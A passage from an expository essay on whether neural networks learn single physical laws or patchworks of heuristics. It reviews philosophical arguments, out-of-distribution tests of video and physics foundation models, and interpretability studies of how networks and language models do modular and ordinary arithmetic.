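Both examples rest on a limit argument, which shows that each simple rule is what remains of one formula when some quantity becomes very small or very large. The formula also gives the size of each rule's error and where that error starts to matter. In a true patchwork, each of these facts must be specified separately, which takes extra bits. For example, if the network that switches from 1/r² to 1/r at two solar masses has rules that agree at 1 AU, the force on a planet at 5 AU jumps fivefold when the star's mass goes from 1.99 to 2.01 Suns. Neither formula explains the jump or why it happens at two solar masses.

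Some heuristics are limiting cases of the correct law. "Continue in a straight line" is Newton's rule without the gravity term, which is proportional to GM/r² and so is tiny for a planet as far out as Neptune. If a network drops the term only where it is negligible, it should switch to the straight-line rule at twice the distance around a star four times as heavy. If it switches at the same distance for every star, the law doesn't explain the switch, and the network is using a heuristic.

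A single law can produce an abrupt change, so one alone doesn't prove a patchwork. At a Reynolds number of around 300,000, the drag coefficient of a smooth sphere suddenly falls to less than half its value. This happens because the thin layer of fluid next to the sphere becomes turbulent, but the same fluid equations hold before and after the drop. If we saw only a network's drag predictions, we might well mistake the drop for a boundary between two rules.

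### Is nature itself a patchwork?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that nature has one set of laws. In the opening of her 1999 book *The Dappled World*, quoted in *Heterogeneity according to Cartwright* (2014), she calls the laws that describe the world "a patchwork, not a pyramid". She summarises her view in *Introduction*, arguing that even our best-tested laws hold only so long as nothing happens that the theory's concepts can't represent. She attributes regular behaviour to what she calls nomological machines, fixed arrangements of parts that are shielded from interference, such as the planetary system.

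A banknote fluttering down in a public square is outside any such machine. Physicists say that it obeys F = ma, with forces from the wind as well as gravity. Cartwright answers that no theory has a formula for those wind forces, so the claim that the law covers the banknote goes beyond the evidence.

Another philosopher, Hoefer, replies in *For Fundamentalism* that matter everywhere consists of the same few kinds of particle. A hydrogen atom in a laboratory is much the same as one in a living room, so the simplest hypothesis is that the same equations govern both. He also objects that Cartwright comes close to saying that laws hold only where someone has shown that they do, which would rule out induction. Cartwright answers that a theory holds more widely than that, wherever its concepts can correctly describe all the relevant features. She thinks Hoefer's hypothesis tacitly assumes that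 a theory that can represent some of the relevant features can represent all of them. Hoefer is defending the ideal laws of a future physics, and he concedes that Cartwright's view would be more accurate if physics stopped where it is now.

In *The Reach of the Law*, Lipton distinguishes the claim that different regions of the world have different laws from the bolder claim that some regions have no law at all. Cartwright holds the bolder view. Lipton can't tell whether our record of successes and failures would have looked any different if that view were false, since we might fail to model a fluttering banknote only because it is too complicated. In *Reply*, Cartwright agrees that the evidence isn't compelling in either direction.

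Hoefer's appeal to simplicity resembles an argument from description length, since stating one law for laboratories and living rooms takes fewer bits than stating two. But description length also includes the bits needed to encode errors, and nobody can calculate the errors in Newtonian predictions for a windblown banknote without a formula for the wind's force.

This dispute doesn't excuse the orbit transformer's failure to learn a single law. Vafa and colleagues simulated every solar system with the same law, so any switch between rules in the transformer's predictions comes from the transformer itself. The worlds of the AI Physicist have four regions, each with its own law, and a network that forced a single formula on all of them would be coherent but wrong. There, we should check whether the network switches rules at the boundaries between regions.

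With real measurements we often don't know which of these cases we are in, so the claim that a network holds one law needs a stated domain. "One light planet around one star" is a domain in Cartwright's sense, since it names the features that matter and excludes interference. We have to choose this domain before testing. If we choose it afterwards to cover the systems where the predictions were good, Hoefer's complaint applies, because the network would then hold its law only where we have already seen it succeed.

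## Does the law hold in conditions the network was not trained on?

A law usually applies beyond the training data. Every orbit in Vafa and colleagues' training data was a closed ellipse, but Newton's law also covers planets that escape. Suppose a planet moves in a circle and its star suddenly loses half its mass. The planet's speed is now exactly the escape speed, so it leaves on an open curve. A network that applies Newton's law needs only a few positions after the change to infer the new GM and can then predict the escape, whereas a network that copies the position from one period ago will predict that the planet returns.

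Testing a network in new conditions distinguishes a law from a patchwork, because a law keeps the same φ and g throughout its domain, while a heuristic is reliable only near the cases it was learned from.

The new conditions should also break links between quantities that vary together in the training data. *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) gives an example in which Z = P + a little noise and Y = 2Z − 3P + a little noise. In observational data, Z and P rise together, so Y falls by about 0.97 on average when Z is higher by 1. If an experimenter intervenes to set Z, P no longer changes with it, and raising Z by 1 raises Y by 2. A rule fitted to the observational data predicts that data well but wrongly predicts that Y will fall when the experimenter raises Z.

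### Copying the nearest training case

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, changed the conditions to test whether video models had learned physical laws. They simulated coloured balls that moved at a constant speed, collided, or fell after a sideways launch. They trained diffusion models, which generate video by removing noise step by step, on 30,000 to 3 million clips. Each model received the first three frames of a clip, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest.

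For a ball moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million clips, had an average velocity error of 0.012 on sizes and speeds within the training range. Measuring speeds from pixels gave an error of 0.010 even on the true clips. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. A smaller model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips.

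Kang and colleagues conclude from the errors that the models imitate the closest training case instead of abstracting a rule. When they trained on speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and tested on speeds from 1.0 to 2.5, the generated balls moved too fast. When the training clips also included mirror images, so that some balls moved left, a slow ball moving right sometimes reversed direction. In another test, the training clips showed only red balls and blue squares. The model turned blue balls into blue squares right after the opening frames, and red squares into balls, in all 1,400 test cases.

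The models did much better at recombining familiar parts. Scenes with four kinds of object drawn from eight allow 70 combinations. Human judges found 67% of the clips with new combinations physically implausible when the model had trained on 6 combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60.

Diffusion models trained on simple tasks don't generalize far beyond their training data. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), models drew objects correctly up to about 4 pixels above the largest training radius and 2 pixels below the smallest. At all but one of the out-of-range radii, the drawn radius was closer to the requested radius than the nearest training radius was, so the models weren't purely copying.

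### A lamp in an earthquake

Kang and colleagues trained their models from scratch on simple shapes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, started with six large models that other groups had already trained to generate a video from its first image, and adapted each one to a single task. A lamp hangs from a ceiling on a rigid rod, an earthquake shakes the ceiling sideways, and the model must generate 12 seconds of the lamp's motion from the first image and a record of the shaking.

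Li and colleagues froze the models' original parameters and trained only small additions to them, on 5,206 simulated videos. The training objective rewarded the models for reproducing the videos and contained no term for any physical law. Before this training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

The lamp's angle θ from the vertical follows

d²θ/dt² + 2ζω × dθ/dt + ω² sin θ = −(1/L) × d²u/dt² × cos θ, with ω² = g/L

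Here u is the position of the ceiling, g is the acceleration of gravity (not the function g in the working definition), ζ is the damping, and L is an effective length that sets the natural period. Under the working definition, L is a context constant because it differs from lamp to lamp.

A model could get the largest part of this motion right and miss the rest, so Li and colleagues tested three effects, each smaller than the last, which they call tiers.

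1. **Resonance.** For small swings, the lamp follows the ceiling when the ceiling moves slowly, swings most when the shaking matches its natural frequency, and hardly moves when the shaking is much faster.
2. **The arc.** The rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so the lamp must rise as it swings out. On a rod of 1 m, a 10° swing moves the lamp 174 mm sideways and 15 mm up, which is less than one pixel (20.4 mm) in these videos. At 30° it rises 134 mm.
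3. **Softening.** The period grows with the size of the swing, to about T × (1 + θ₀²/16), where T is the period of tiny swings and θ₀ is the largest angle in radians, so a 60° swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10° swing. Li and colleagues released the lamp at various angles without any shaking and measured the period in the generated video.

A model passed the second or third tier only if its typical result was closer to the true value than to the value without the effect. The errors in the table are averages over 400 test cases with new earthquakes, buildings, lengths or objects.

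| Model | Error in sideways position (mm) | Resonance | Arc | Softening, after 2 s of motion | Softening, from one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 18.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes, in 3 of 4 runs |
| Hunyuan | 22.3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Helios | 24.3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cosmos | 24.9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kandinsky | 25.7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SANA | 62.0 | yes | no | no | no |

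The third tier is the most surprising, because the effect is barely present in the training data. Over two-second training clips, the rise along the arc contributed 5.8% as much squared displacement as the swing, and the nonlinear correction only 0.74%. Most of that 0.74% came from the 1% of clips in which the lamp swung beyond 45°. The five models therefore learned softening from a few examples and didn't have to extrapolate it from small swings.

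The pass mark is also lenient. Across the five models, the typical lengthening of the period ranged from 0.60 to 1.32 times the true amount. At 60°, that would be 4.3% to 9.4% instead of 7.1%.

The models might have copied the period from the two seconds of motion they were given. To check, Li and colleagues replaced that motion with the swing of an idealised pendulum whose period does not depend on amplitude. The replacement ended in the same frame as the original. A model that copied the period would then have shown no softening, meaning no increase in period with amplitude. The measured softening fell by only 2% to 20% of the true amount.

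### Editing the earthquake

A model might reproduce a lamp's motion by matching the earthquake to a similar one in its training data. Li and colleagues tested this by intervening halfway through. In 24 unseen cases, they halved, switched or stopped the shaking after 6 seconds, which gave 63 altered versions. They then compared the change in the generated motion with the change in the true motion:

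N = (typical size of the error in the change) / (typical size of the true change)

N is 0 for a perfect response, and a model that ignored the edit would score above 0.74 in every version. Li and colleagues required an N below 0.5 and a positive correlation with the true change. Wan, which had the lowest error overall, met this standard in 60 of the 63 versions. Four other models met it in 53 to 63 versions, and SANA met it in 27. No training video contained such an edit, so matching whole earthquakes can't explain these results.

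The models also inferred the context constant, the lamp's length, from the picture. They received the length as a number too, but in training that number never disagreed with the picture. When Li and colleagues supplied the wrong number, the models still swung the lamp at the period that fitted the picture. With the same false length of 1.134 m supplied for every lamp, the lengths implied by the motion still followed the true lengths (0.70 to 1.76 m), with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99.

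The shortest and longest of these lamps are outside the training range of 0.81 to 1.51 m. A model that imitated the nearest training case would make a 1.76 m lamp swing like a 1.51 m lamp. The median error in Wan's implied lengths was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14–17% away. The implied lengths for Wan, Hunyuan and Helios always fell outside the training range on the correct side. In scenes with two or three lamps, each lamp swung at its own period, although the training scenes had only one lamp each.

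### A law needs a state

Hunyuan had the second-lowest error and passed all three tiers when it received two seconds of motion. But when Li and colleagues gave it a single image of a lamp held at 60°, the lamp stayed frozen in mid-air in all 40 trials. Helios gave the same result. Three other models produced swings that shrank, swings whose period stayed constant or shortened with amplitude, or no swing at all. Only Wan usually produced a correct swing. When Hunyuan instead received two seconds of a true swing ending in the same pose, its lamp swung at once, with a longer period for larger swings.

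Li and colleagues conclude that Hunyuan had a law of gravity for large angles but failed to infer the lamp's state. In terms of the working definition, the function g was intact and the state map φ failed on that input. A test that scores only the final video can't distinguish a failure of φ from a failure of g, so the frozen lamp alone would have suggested that Hunyuan had no such law.

A lamp at rest at 60° has a definite state, with an angle of 60° and a velocity of zero, and the law gives it a strong pull towards the bottom, so a wrong velocity couldn't freeze it. Either the model failed to turn the unfamiliar picture into an angle, or it had a separate rule for opening images, which in training always showed a lamp hanging at rest. A separate rule would be a small patchwork. But all six models swung the lamp in at least 78 of 80 releases from 10° and 20°, which fits a misreading of unfamiliar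 poses better than a blanket rule that opening images stay still.

The distinction also applies to the older result. When a slow ball speeds up right after the opening frames, the model may have misread its speed as a familiar one and then correctly kept it constant. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, the project page for that study, describes an experiment that suggests misreading is not the whole explanation. Kang and colleagues gave a model the initial state of two colliding balls as numbers as well as the frames, and its errors outside the training range rose slightly. But the numbers were also out of range, so the model may have misread them too.

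To make a long prediction, a model has to read the state and then carry it forward. The six models generate two seconds at a time, and each new stretch starts from the last two seconds of the model's own video. When Li and colleagues replaced those two seconds with the true video, the error in the next stretch fell by 61–76%. When they froze the true video at its last frame, which kept the lamp's position but removed its motion, the error was about ten times larger than with the moving video.

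*Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark for video models, points to the same weakness. Models generally scored worse on scenes where one law takes over from another than on scenes with a single law. The paper attributes this to models losing track of positions and velocities when the law changes.

A model can also hold information that its videos don't show. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran clips of possible and impossible events through three video models and trained linear probes on the models' activations to tell the two kinds of clip apart. Probes on the best model reached an average accuracy of 81%, against 50% for guessing. Probes on the compressed clips that the models received as input reached only 50%, so the models had computed this information. Esmati and colleagues note that such models often break the same laws in the videos they generate.

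### Small errors and broken laws

Average error is a poor guide to whether a network has learned a law if the law's effect may not show in a video. Wan's median sideways error on unseen cases was 23% of the size of the lamp's motion, or about 5% in squared terms. The nonlinear correction for softening made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training clips. A model could therefore ignore softening altogether and barely change its score, though the comparison is rough because the training clips were shorter than the test videos.

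Li and colleagues show this with two networks they trained from scratch on the lamp videos. On 120 validation cases, the networks' error was about half of Wan's, and both passed the softening test after two seconds of motion. But when given a single image at 45° or 60°, neither kept the lamp's shape. When given three lamps, both merged them into one in the middle, where every training video had a lamp. Although the two networks scored better than Wan, what they had learned worked in fewer conditions.

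A large error can likewise hide an intact law. When Li and colleagues removed a small set of added parameters from a version of Wan, its error grew 4.5-fold, but it still passed all three tiers. The error grew mainly because one constant was wrong, and the lamp now swung as if its length were 0.90 of the true one. A freely swinging lamp 1.1 m long has a period of 2.10 s, and one with 0.90 of that length has a period of 2.00 s. After 12 seconds, the two lamps are almost a third of a cycle apart, and the distance between them can be larger than the swing's amplitude, even though both follow the same law.

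Brief events are a harder case. Li and colleagues also trained Wan on a block that rocks on the floor and loses speed each time it lands. The model got the rocking roughly right, but its block lost only 0.31 of the true amount of speed at each landing. Replacing the model's own video with the true one at each stretch lowered the position error by about a fifth, but the landings were still wrong.

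### Physics models under new conditions

A physics foundation model is a large network trained to forecast many kinds of physical system, such as waves, fluids and chemical reactions. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five designs on eight systems, each following a fixed equation. They used four versions of each design, one that started untrained and three pretrained at different sizes, and took 60,000 measurements in all.

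They varied the time between frames and the complexity of the starting pattern, with five settings for each. The models trained on only three of the 25 pairings. The next table gives the average error as a fraction of the size of the true field, and the average ratio of a model's error to its error on the three training pairings.

| Test conditions | Average error | Average ratio to familiar error |
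|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairings | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| Familiar settings in new pairings | 0.282 | 2.57 |
| New complexity | 0.287 | 2.55 |
| New time between frames | 0.428 | 4.75 |
| Both new | 0.419 | 4.75 |

In the worst rows, the average error less than doubles while the ratio rises almost fivefold, because the ratio can grow very large where the familiar error is tiny. On the easiest system, the median error under familiar conditions was 0.011, so a tenfold rise would leave an error of 0.11. The ratio also makes good models look fragile. On the two worst rows, it averaged 3.24 for the versions without pretraining and 6.28 for the largest pretrained ones, partly because the largest had improved more on the familiar pairings.

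The large errors with a new time between frames are nevertheless hard to reconcile with a single law, because none of these equations changes when the time between frames does. A network that applied the equation would treat the time step as a context constant, infer it from the five input frames, and forecast as before. The models may have no such equation, or they may have one and misjudge the time step. Chu and colleagues scored the forecasts but didn't separate these possibilities. They propose studying next how models infer the governing conditions from a few frames.

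Pretraining on many systems didn't fix the problem. In 15 of the 40 pairings of model design and system, the pretrained model did worse than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Pretraining reduced one design's error by 38% on a decaying turbulent flow but roughly tripled it on a model of a spreading population. These results look more like a bias toward certain kinds of pattern than like knowledge that carries over between systems.

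### Tables of measurements

Tabular foundation models fill in missing entries in a table without further training. Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, tested four of them on tables generated from 316 physical equations and compared them with six standard methods fitted to each table. Some test rows came from the same range as the given rows, and others from a surrounding region twice as wide.

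The tabular models were the most accurate overall, both inside and outside the range. But their lead narrowed outside it, where all the methods tended to fail in similar ways. In one test, Tenachi and colleagues gave the models 200 exact points from a damped oscillation between times 0 and 2 and had them predict the values up to time 6. The models reproduced the oscillation up to time 2, but after that they settled to a nearly constant value within about half a period. One kept oscillating for roughly a quarter of a period before it settled.

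Units offer another way to change the conditions. A law doesn't depend on whether we measure in metres or miles, and this limits its form. The period of a small pendulum swing depends on its length and on the strength of gravity, and only one combination of the two, √(L/g), has units of time. So a model given a table with those two columns has only a constant to learn. A model that exploited units would find such tables easier than others with the same number of columns. Tenachi and colleagues found that errors tracked the number of columns. One model did especially well on the 26 tables where units fix everything but a constant, but those laws are also simple in form, which the researchers think is the more likely reason.

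Nee and colleagues greatly reduced a network's error outside its training range by building in a scaling rule. They trained small networks to predict an energy gap in a simple model of two interacting electrons from two other energies, t and U. Training used U between 0.5 and 2, and testing used U between 20 and 200, with the ratio t/U kept in the same range. A network that received t and U separately had a typical error of 52.3%, while one that received only t/U and predicted the gap as a fraction of U had a typical error of 0.0768%. Because the researchers supplied the scaling rule, the result is little evidence of what networks find unaided.

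### Forecasting a system without knowing its law

A network can also forecast a new system without representing its law. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, trained small two-layer transformers, each on one variable of a single dynamical system. They then had each transformer continue a list of values from a different system, with no further training. Across 100 pairs of systems, the forecasts beat simple baselines such as always predicting the mean.

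Bao and colleagues traced the method to two steps:

1. The transformer describes the current state by the last few values in the list. A theorem by Floris Takens says that enough recent values of one variable can stand in for the variables that nobody recorded.
2. It uses what followed similar values earlier in the list to estimate how likely each next value is. The table of these probabilities is called a transfer operator.

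Several measurements support this account. The number of recent values that mattered grew in proportion to the complexity of the hidden system. The error in the transformer's long-run statistics shrank in inverse proportion to the length of the list, as it should if the transformer counts transitions. The main time scales in its table matched those of the true system. The error was higher when the new system's statistics differed more from those of the training system.

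These transformers use the same two steps for every system, as a single law would, but the working definition excludes their method because it requires θ to be a short list of constants. Bao and colleagues divided the values into 100 bins, so even the simplest table of transitions from one value to the next has 10,000 entries. The transformer must estimate these afresh for each system, whereas Newton's law takes one number, GM.

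A suitable test would use states that never appear in the list of observed positions. A table of transitions built from a few years of the Earth's positions can predict more of the Earth's orbit, but it contains nothing about motion at Jupiter's distance. With Newton's law, we can calculate the Sun's GM from the Earth's positions and then predict Jupiter's motion from two of Jupiter's positions. Continuing a long list of positions from a new system is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a law.

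### How much a finite set of conditions can show

Two rules are much easier to tell apart in some conditions than in others. Nee and colleagues calculated that if the rules' predictions first differ at order xᵏ, where x is the size of the disturbance, the number of noisy measurements needed to distinguish them grows as 1/x²ᵏ. For the lamp, the true pendulum and the idealised one first differ in position at order θ₀³, so k is 3. If the measurement errors are random and equally large at every angle, distinguishing the two at 10° takes 6⁶, or about 47,000, times as many measurements as at 60°. A network that has no softening at all could therefore pass thousands of tests with small swings.

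A patchwork that covers enough conditions can pass any finite set of tests, however well chosen. If a network succeeds in all of 63 randomly drawn conditions, we can say with 95% confidence that it would fail in fewer than about 5% of conditions *drawn in the same way*, but we can't say anything about conditions that the draw would never produce. For example, the lamps in the main tests were at most 1.76 m long, so a model that switched to a different rule at 3 m would have passed all of those tests.

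Failure in new conditions is also ambiguous, because a coherent but false law fails there too. The idealised pendulum law, for example, gives the same period for swings of every size, so it is wrong at 60°. The pattern of errors can help distinguish the two cases. A false law's errors change smoothly and predictably with the conditions, whereas a network that imitates its nearest training case produces outputs that shift towards that case, as the slow balls shifted towards the training speeds.

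Passing a test is stronger evidence for a single law when a patchwork would have needed an extra rule to pass it. Without retraining, Wan generated a video of a lamp in a real photograph swinging with a period that matched its length in the picture. It also generated three lamps side by side, each swinging with its own period. The lamp videos it was trained on included neither situation, so a patchwork would have needed rules that this training hadn't rewarded. However, Wan could have learned some of those rules from its original training on ordinary video, and the videos it generates can't rule that out.

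## Does the network use the same mechanism in every context?

A patchwork of rules can pass any finite set of tests, so evidence from inside the network is also useful. If the same parts of a network do the same job for short and long lamps, we have some reason to expect them to do it for a lamp longer than any we tested.

A mechanism is the series of calculations that turns a network's input into its output. Two networks can produce the same output for every input using different mechanisms, as the two networks that drew the same skull did. To find out which mechanism a network uses, researchers intervene on it by changing some of its activations while it runs, then measure how the output changes. To test for a single mechanism, they choose a quantity that the law uses, use the law to predict how changing it should affect the output, and then change it inside the network. The network uses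 one mechanism if the same intervention has the predicted effect in every context.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition, which a network can learn to do by combining rotations, is the clearest case of a correct rule in an unfamiliar basis. To combine two rotations, a network can use a formula from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why one circle isn't enough. Suppose the circle has 113 positions, and each possible answer gets a score equal to the cosine of its angle from the true sum. The right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.998, too close to separate reliably. The network therefore uses several circles that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. On a circle that turns 40 times as fast, the neighbours score only −0.61. An answer off by 3 still scores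 1.91 out of 2 on these two circles together, so the network needs a few more.

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tests whether trained networks depend on a Fourier basis, a set of sines and cosines of several frequencies. The researchers trained networks on modular addition and subtraction written in several artificial languages. They then recorded one layer's activations for every pair of numbers and kept only the average and five Fourier components. The networks still solved the task, and they needed those components to do so.

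Networks don't all use the circles in the same way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms. On a clock face, 8 + 6 is 2. The Clock algorithm starts at 8 and turns by 6 hours. The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between 8 and 6, which lies in the direction of 7. It then has to convert this direction into the answer, which is 2 because twice 7 is 14. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, so a network using the Pizza algorithm needs other circles for opposite pairs like this. Small changes in the network's width or the strength of its attention could change which algorithm it learned.

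*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two algorithms are the same at a more abstract level. Both resemble the Chinese remainder theorem, in which a few remainders identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In a Pizza network for addition modulo 59, one group of neurons responds to roughly every fourth number. Other groups respond at other spacings, and only the correct answer fits the pattern of every group.

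Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how much detail we include. A network can count as following one law with either the Clock or the Pizza, as long as it uses the same one for every pair of numbers.

### Overwriting a conserved quantity

For physical systems, Liao and Cao designed a simple intervention in *The Objective Decides*, the study in which a probe could read a pendulum's energy from a network that didn't use it. Their test works like this:

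1. Fit a linear probe that reads the energy from one layer's activations. The probe's weights define a direction u among the activations.
2. Pick two moments with different energies, a target s and a donor s′, and run the network on both.
3. Overwrite the target's activations h(s) along u with the donor's value, and leave everything else alone: h(s) + u × (u·h(s′) − u·h(s)).
4. Let the network finish its prediction for one time step, and record how much the output changed.
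5. Repeat this for many pairs and calculate τ, the correlation between the change in the output and the difference in energy.

The output follows the donor's energy closely if τ is near 1 and doesn't follow it if τ is near 0. As controls, Liao and Cao repeated the test with a random direction and with a probe fitted to shuffled energies, and both had to give values near 0.

The next table shows some of the results. The last column comes from a second small network trained to calculate the conserved quantity, or something equivalent, from the activations.

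| System | Conserved quantity | R² of the probe | τ for the next state | τ for the added network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Particle pulled to a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Planet and star | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Planet and star | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Fluid flow (Poseidon-B, a pretrained model) | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

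For the pendulum and the fluid, the two values of τ come from the same frozen activations. The high values show that the added network uses the energy, but the original network's predictions do not depend on it. Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity that a probe can read.

This doesn't count against the networks having learned the right law. Newton's equations predict a pendulum's next state from its angle and speed without using energy, so a network that applied them perfectly would also score 0. To test for a law, we should overwrite a quantity the law uses, such as the star's GM.

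The test can also miss a quantity that the network uses. A wide network may store several copies of a quantity, and overwriting one leaves the others in place. When Liao and Cao widened the added-objective network from 16 to 64 units, the probe's R² stayed at 0.98 but τ fell from 0.70 to 0.19. A more conservative calculation of τ for the pendulum gave 0.17 instead of 0.97, still clearly above zero.

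The opposite error occurs when the conserved quantity is a simple sum of the network's outputs. Total momentum is a sum of velocities, so overwriting it changes the predicted velocities automatically. Liao and Cao treat these cases separately. They list a τ of −1.02 for one of these cases, but a correlation can't be below −1, so that number must measure something else.

They also checked whether the test predicts failures. They trained twelve models on a task that didn't involve orbits and that a model could solve by a shortcut. A probe read the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. For each model, they subtracted τ for its own output from τ for the added objective. This difference correlated at 0.97 with accuracy outside the training distribution. Six models had a difference of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14, and the other six had a difference of about 0.66 and an accuracy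 of 1.00. Two groups this far apart will produce a correlation near 1 however the models vary within each group. The test therefore separated models that relied on the shortcut from those that didn't, but we don't know whether it could rank models in between.

### Correcting a quantity that drifts

Liao and Cao had to name energy in advance. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, searched for a conserved quantity without naming one. Bao, an independent researcher, trained DreamerV3, a network that predicts video, on clips of a swinging pendulum. The search covered polynomials of the network's internal state and looked for one that stays constant along each clip but differs between clips. It scored each candidate by

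(average variance within a clip) / (total variance)

Suppose a candidate takes the values 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 in one clip and 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9 in another. The variance within each clip is about 0.007 and the total variance is about 2.26, so the score is 0.003, close to the score of 0 for a perfectly conserved quantity.

In each of three separately trained networks, the search found a quantity whose correlation with the true energy was between 0.967 and 0.975. In six untrained networks, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91, so a high correlation alone proves little. When Bao trained networks on a pendulum that gradually loses energy, the search found nothing close to constant.

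The energy-like quantity stayed nearly constant while the networks received real frames, but drifted when they continued the video from their own predictions. Bao corrected the drift by pushing the internal state back towards the quantity's starting value at every step. Over 50 steps, this cut the error by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks. Holding randomly chosen polynomials constant instead raised the error by a median of 54%. In one network, however, 3 of the 20 random polynomials did better than the energy-like quantity, and the best cut the error by 22%. Bao fitted the quantity and tested the correction on the same clips.

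These results are compatible with the finding that networks ignore energy at each step. A predicted state with the wrong energy is wrong, so correcting its energy should usually help, even if the network never uses energy in its calculations. The drift shows that the learned rule for predicting the next state isn't exactly Newton's, but the small improvement suggests that most of the error over 50 steps has other causes.

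### Rotation or a bag of heuristics?

Researchers have argued for longer about how language models do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced one component's activations at a time with those from a different prompt to see which components the answer depended on. The important components accounted for 96% of the models' performance. Within these, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do the arithmetic.

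They then plotted each important neuron's activation for all pairs of numbers. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of those answers. They sorted 91% of the important neurons into simple types like this one. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts where that type applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on other prompts. This is the evidence for the "bag of heuristics" that Freeborn cites.

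Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion from similar models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number a by nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first is a straight line and the others are four circles. Together they form a kind of helix. The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit, and the one with T = 2 separates odd from even numbers.

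To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activations for that number with a helix fitted to the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 mostly build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by rotation, as in the Clock algorithm. However, they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two rotations, and their evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which they think probably uses a modified algorithm.

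Much of the conflict is about the level of description. A neuron that is active whenever the sum is even looks like a heuristic if we study it alone, but it's also part of the circle with T = 2. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 could similarly be responding to an arc of a slow circle. GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with both explanations. When it answered a sum with a wrong number, the answer was off by exactly 10 in about 74% of cases. Rotation would produce this pattern if the fast circles were accurate and the slow one wasn't, but so would a set of heuristics in which the rules for the last digit work better than those for the approximate size.

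One substantive disagreement remains, because Nikankin and colleagues found many other types of neuron and so consider circles only part of the mechanism. Some of these neurons may belong to the later layers that turn the sum into an answer, where a different rule for each range of answers would be less surprising.

### The same neurons for sums and months

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on plain sums and on questions about months ("what month is six months after August?"), weekdays and hours. For the month question, the model first calculated 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary sum and then converted 14 into February, although it might have used a separate rotation because months repeat in a cycle of 12.

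Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activations between tasks. When they inserted the part of the activations that holds the answer to "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Inserting the activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Interventions on sums gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high. Interventions in the other direction worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

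Researchers traced the sum to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Switching these off cut the model's accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group calculates the sum's position in a cycle of that length. For 18 + 4, the period-2 group gives "even" and the period-5 group gives "2 more than a multiple of 5". The neurons had similar activity patterns on sums involving months, weekdays and hours.

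This comes close to the standard of one intervention with the predicted effect in every context. Even on questions the model got wrong, like "twenty months after October", the intervention revealed the correct sum of 30 in 63% of cases. So the model often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

The result covers one model and small sums, and the success rates don't rule out other mechanisms. Most of the accuracy that the 28 neurons couldn't preserve was on sums of two large numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so even a coherent mechanism for two-digit numbers may not extend to three digits.

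### A board of "mine" and "yours"

Researchers had a similar debate about Othello networks, first over the basis and then over the mechanism. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that a transformer trained only to predict legal moves held the whole board in its activations. Probes with an extra non-linear layer could read whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes did poorly, so the network seemed to store the board in a complicated form.

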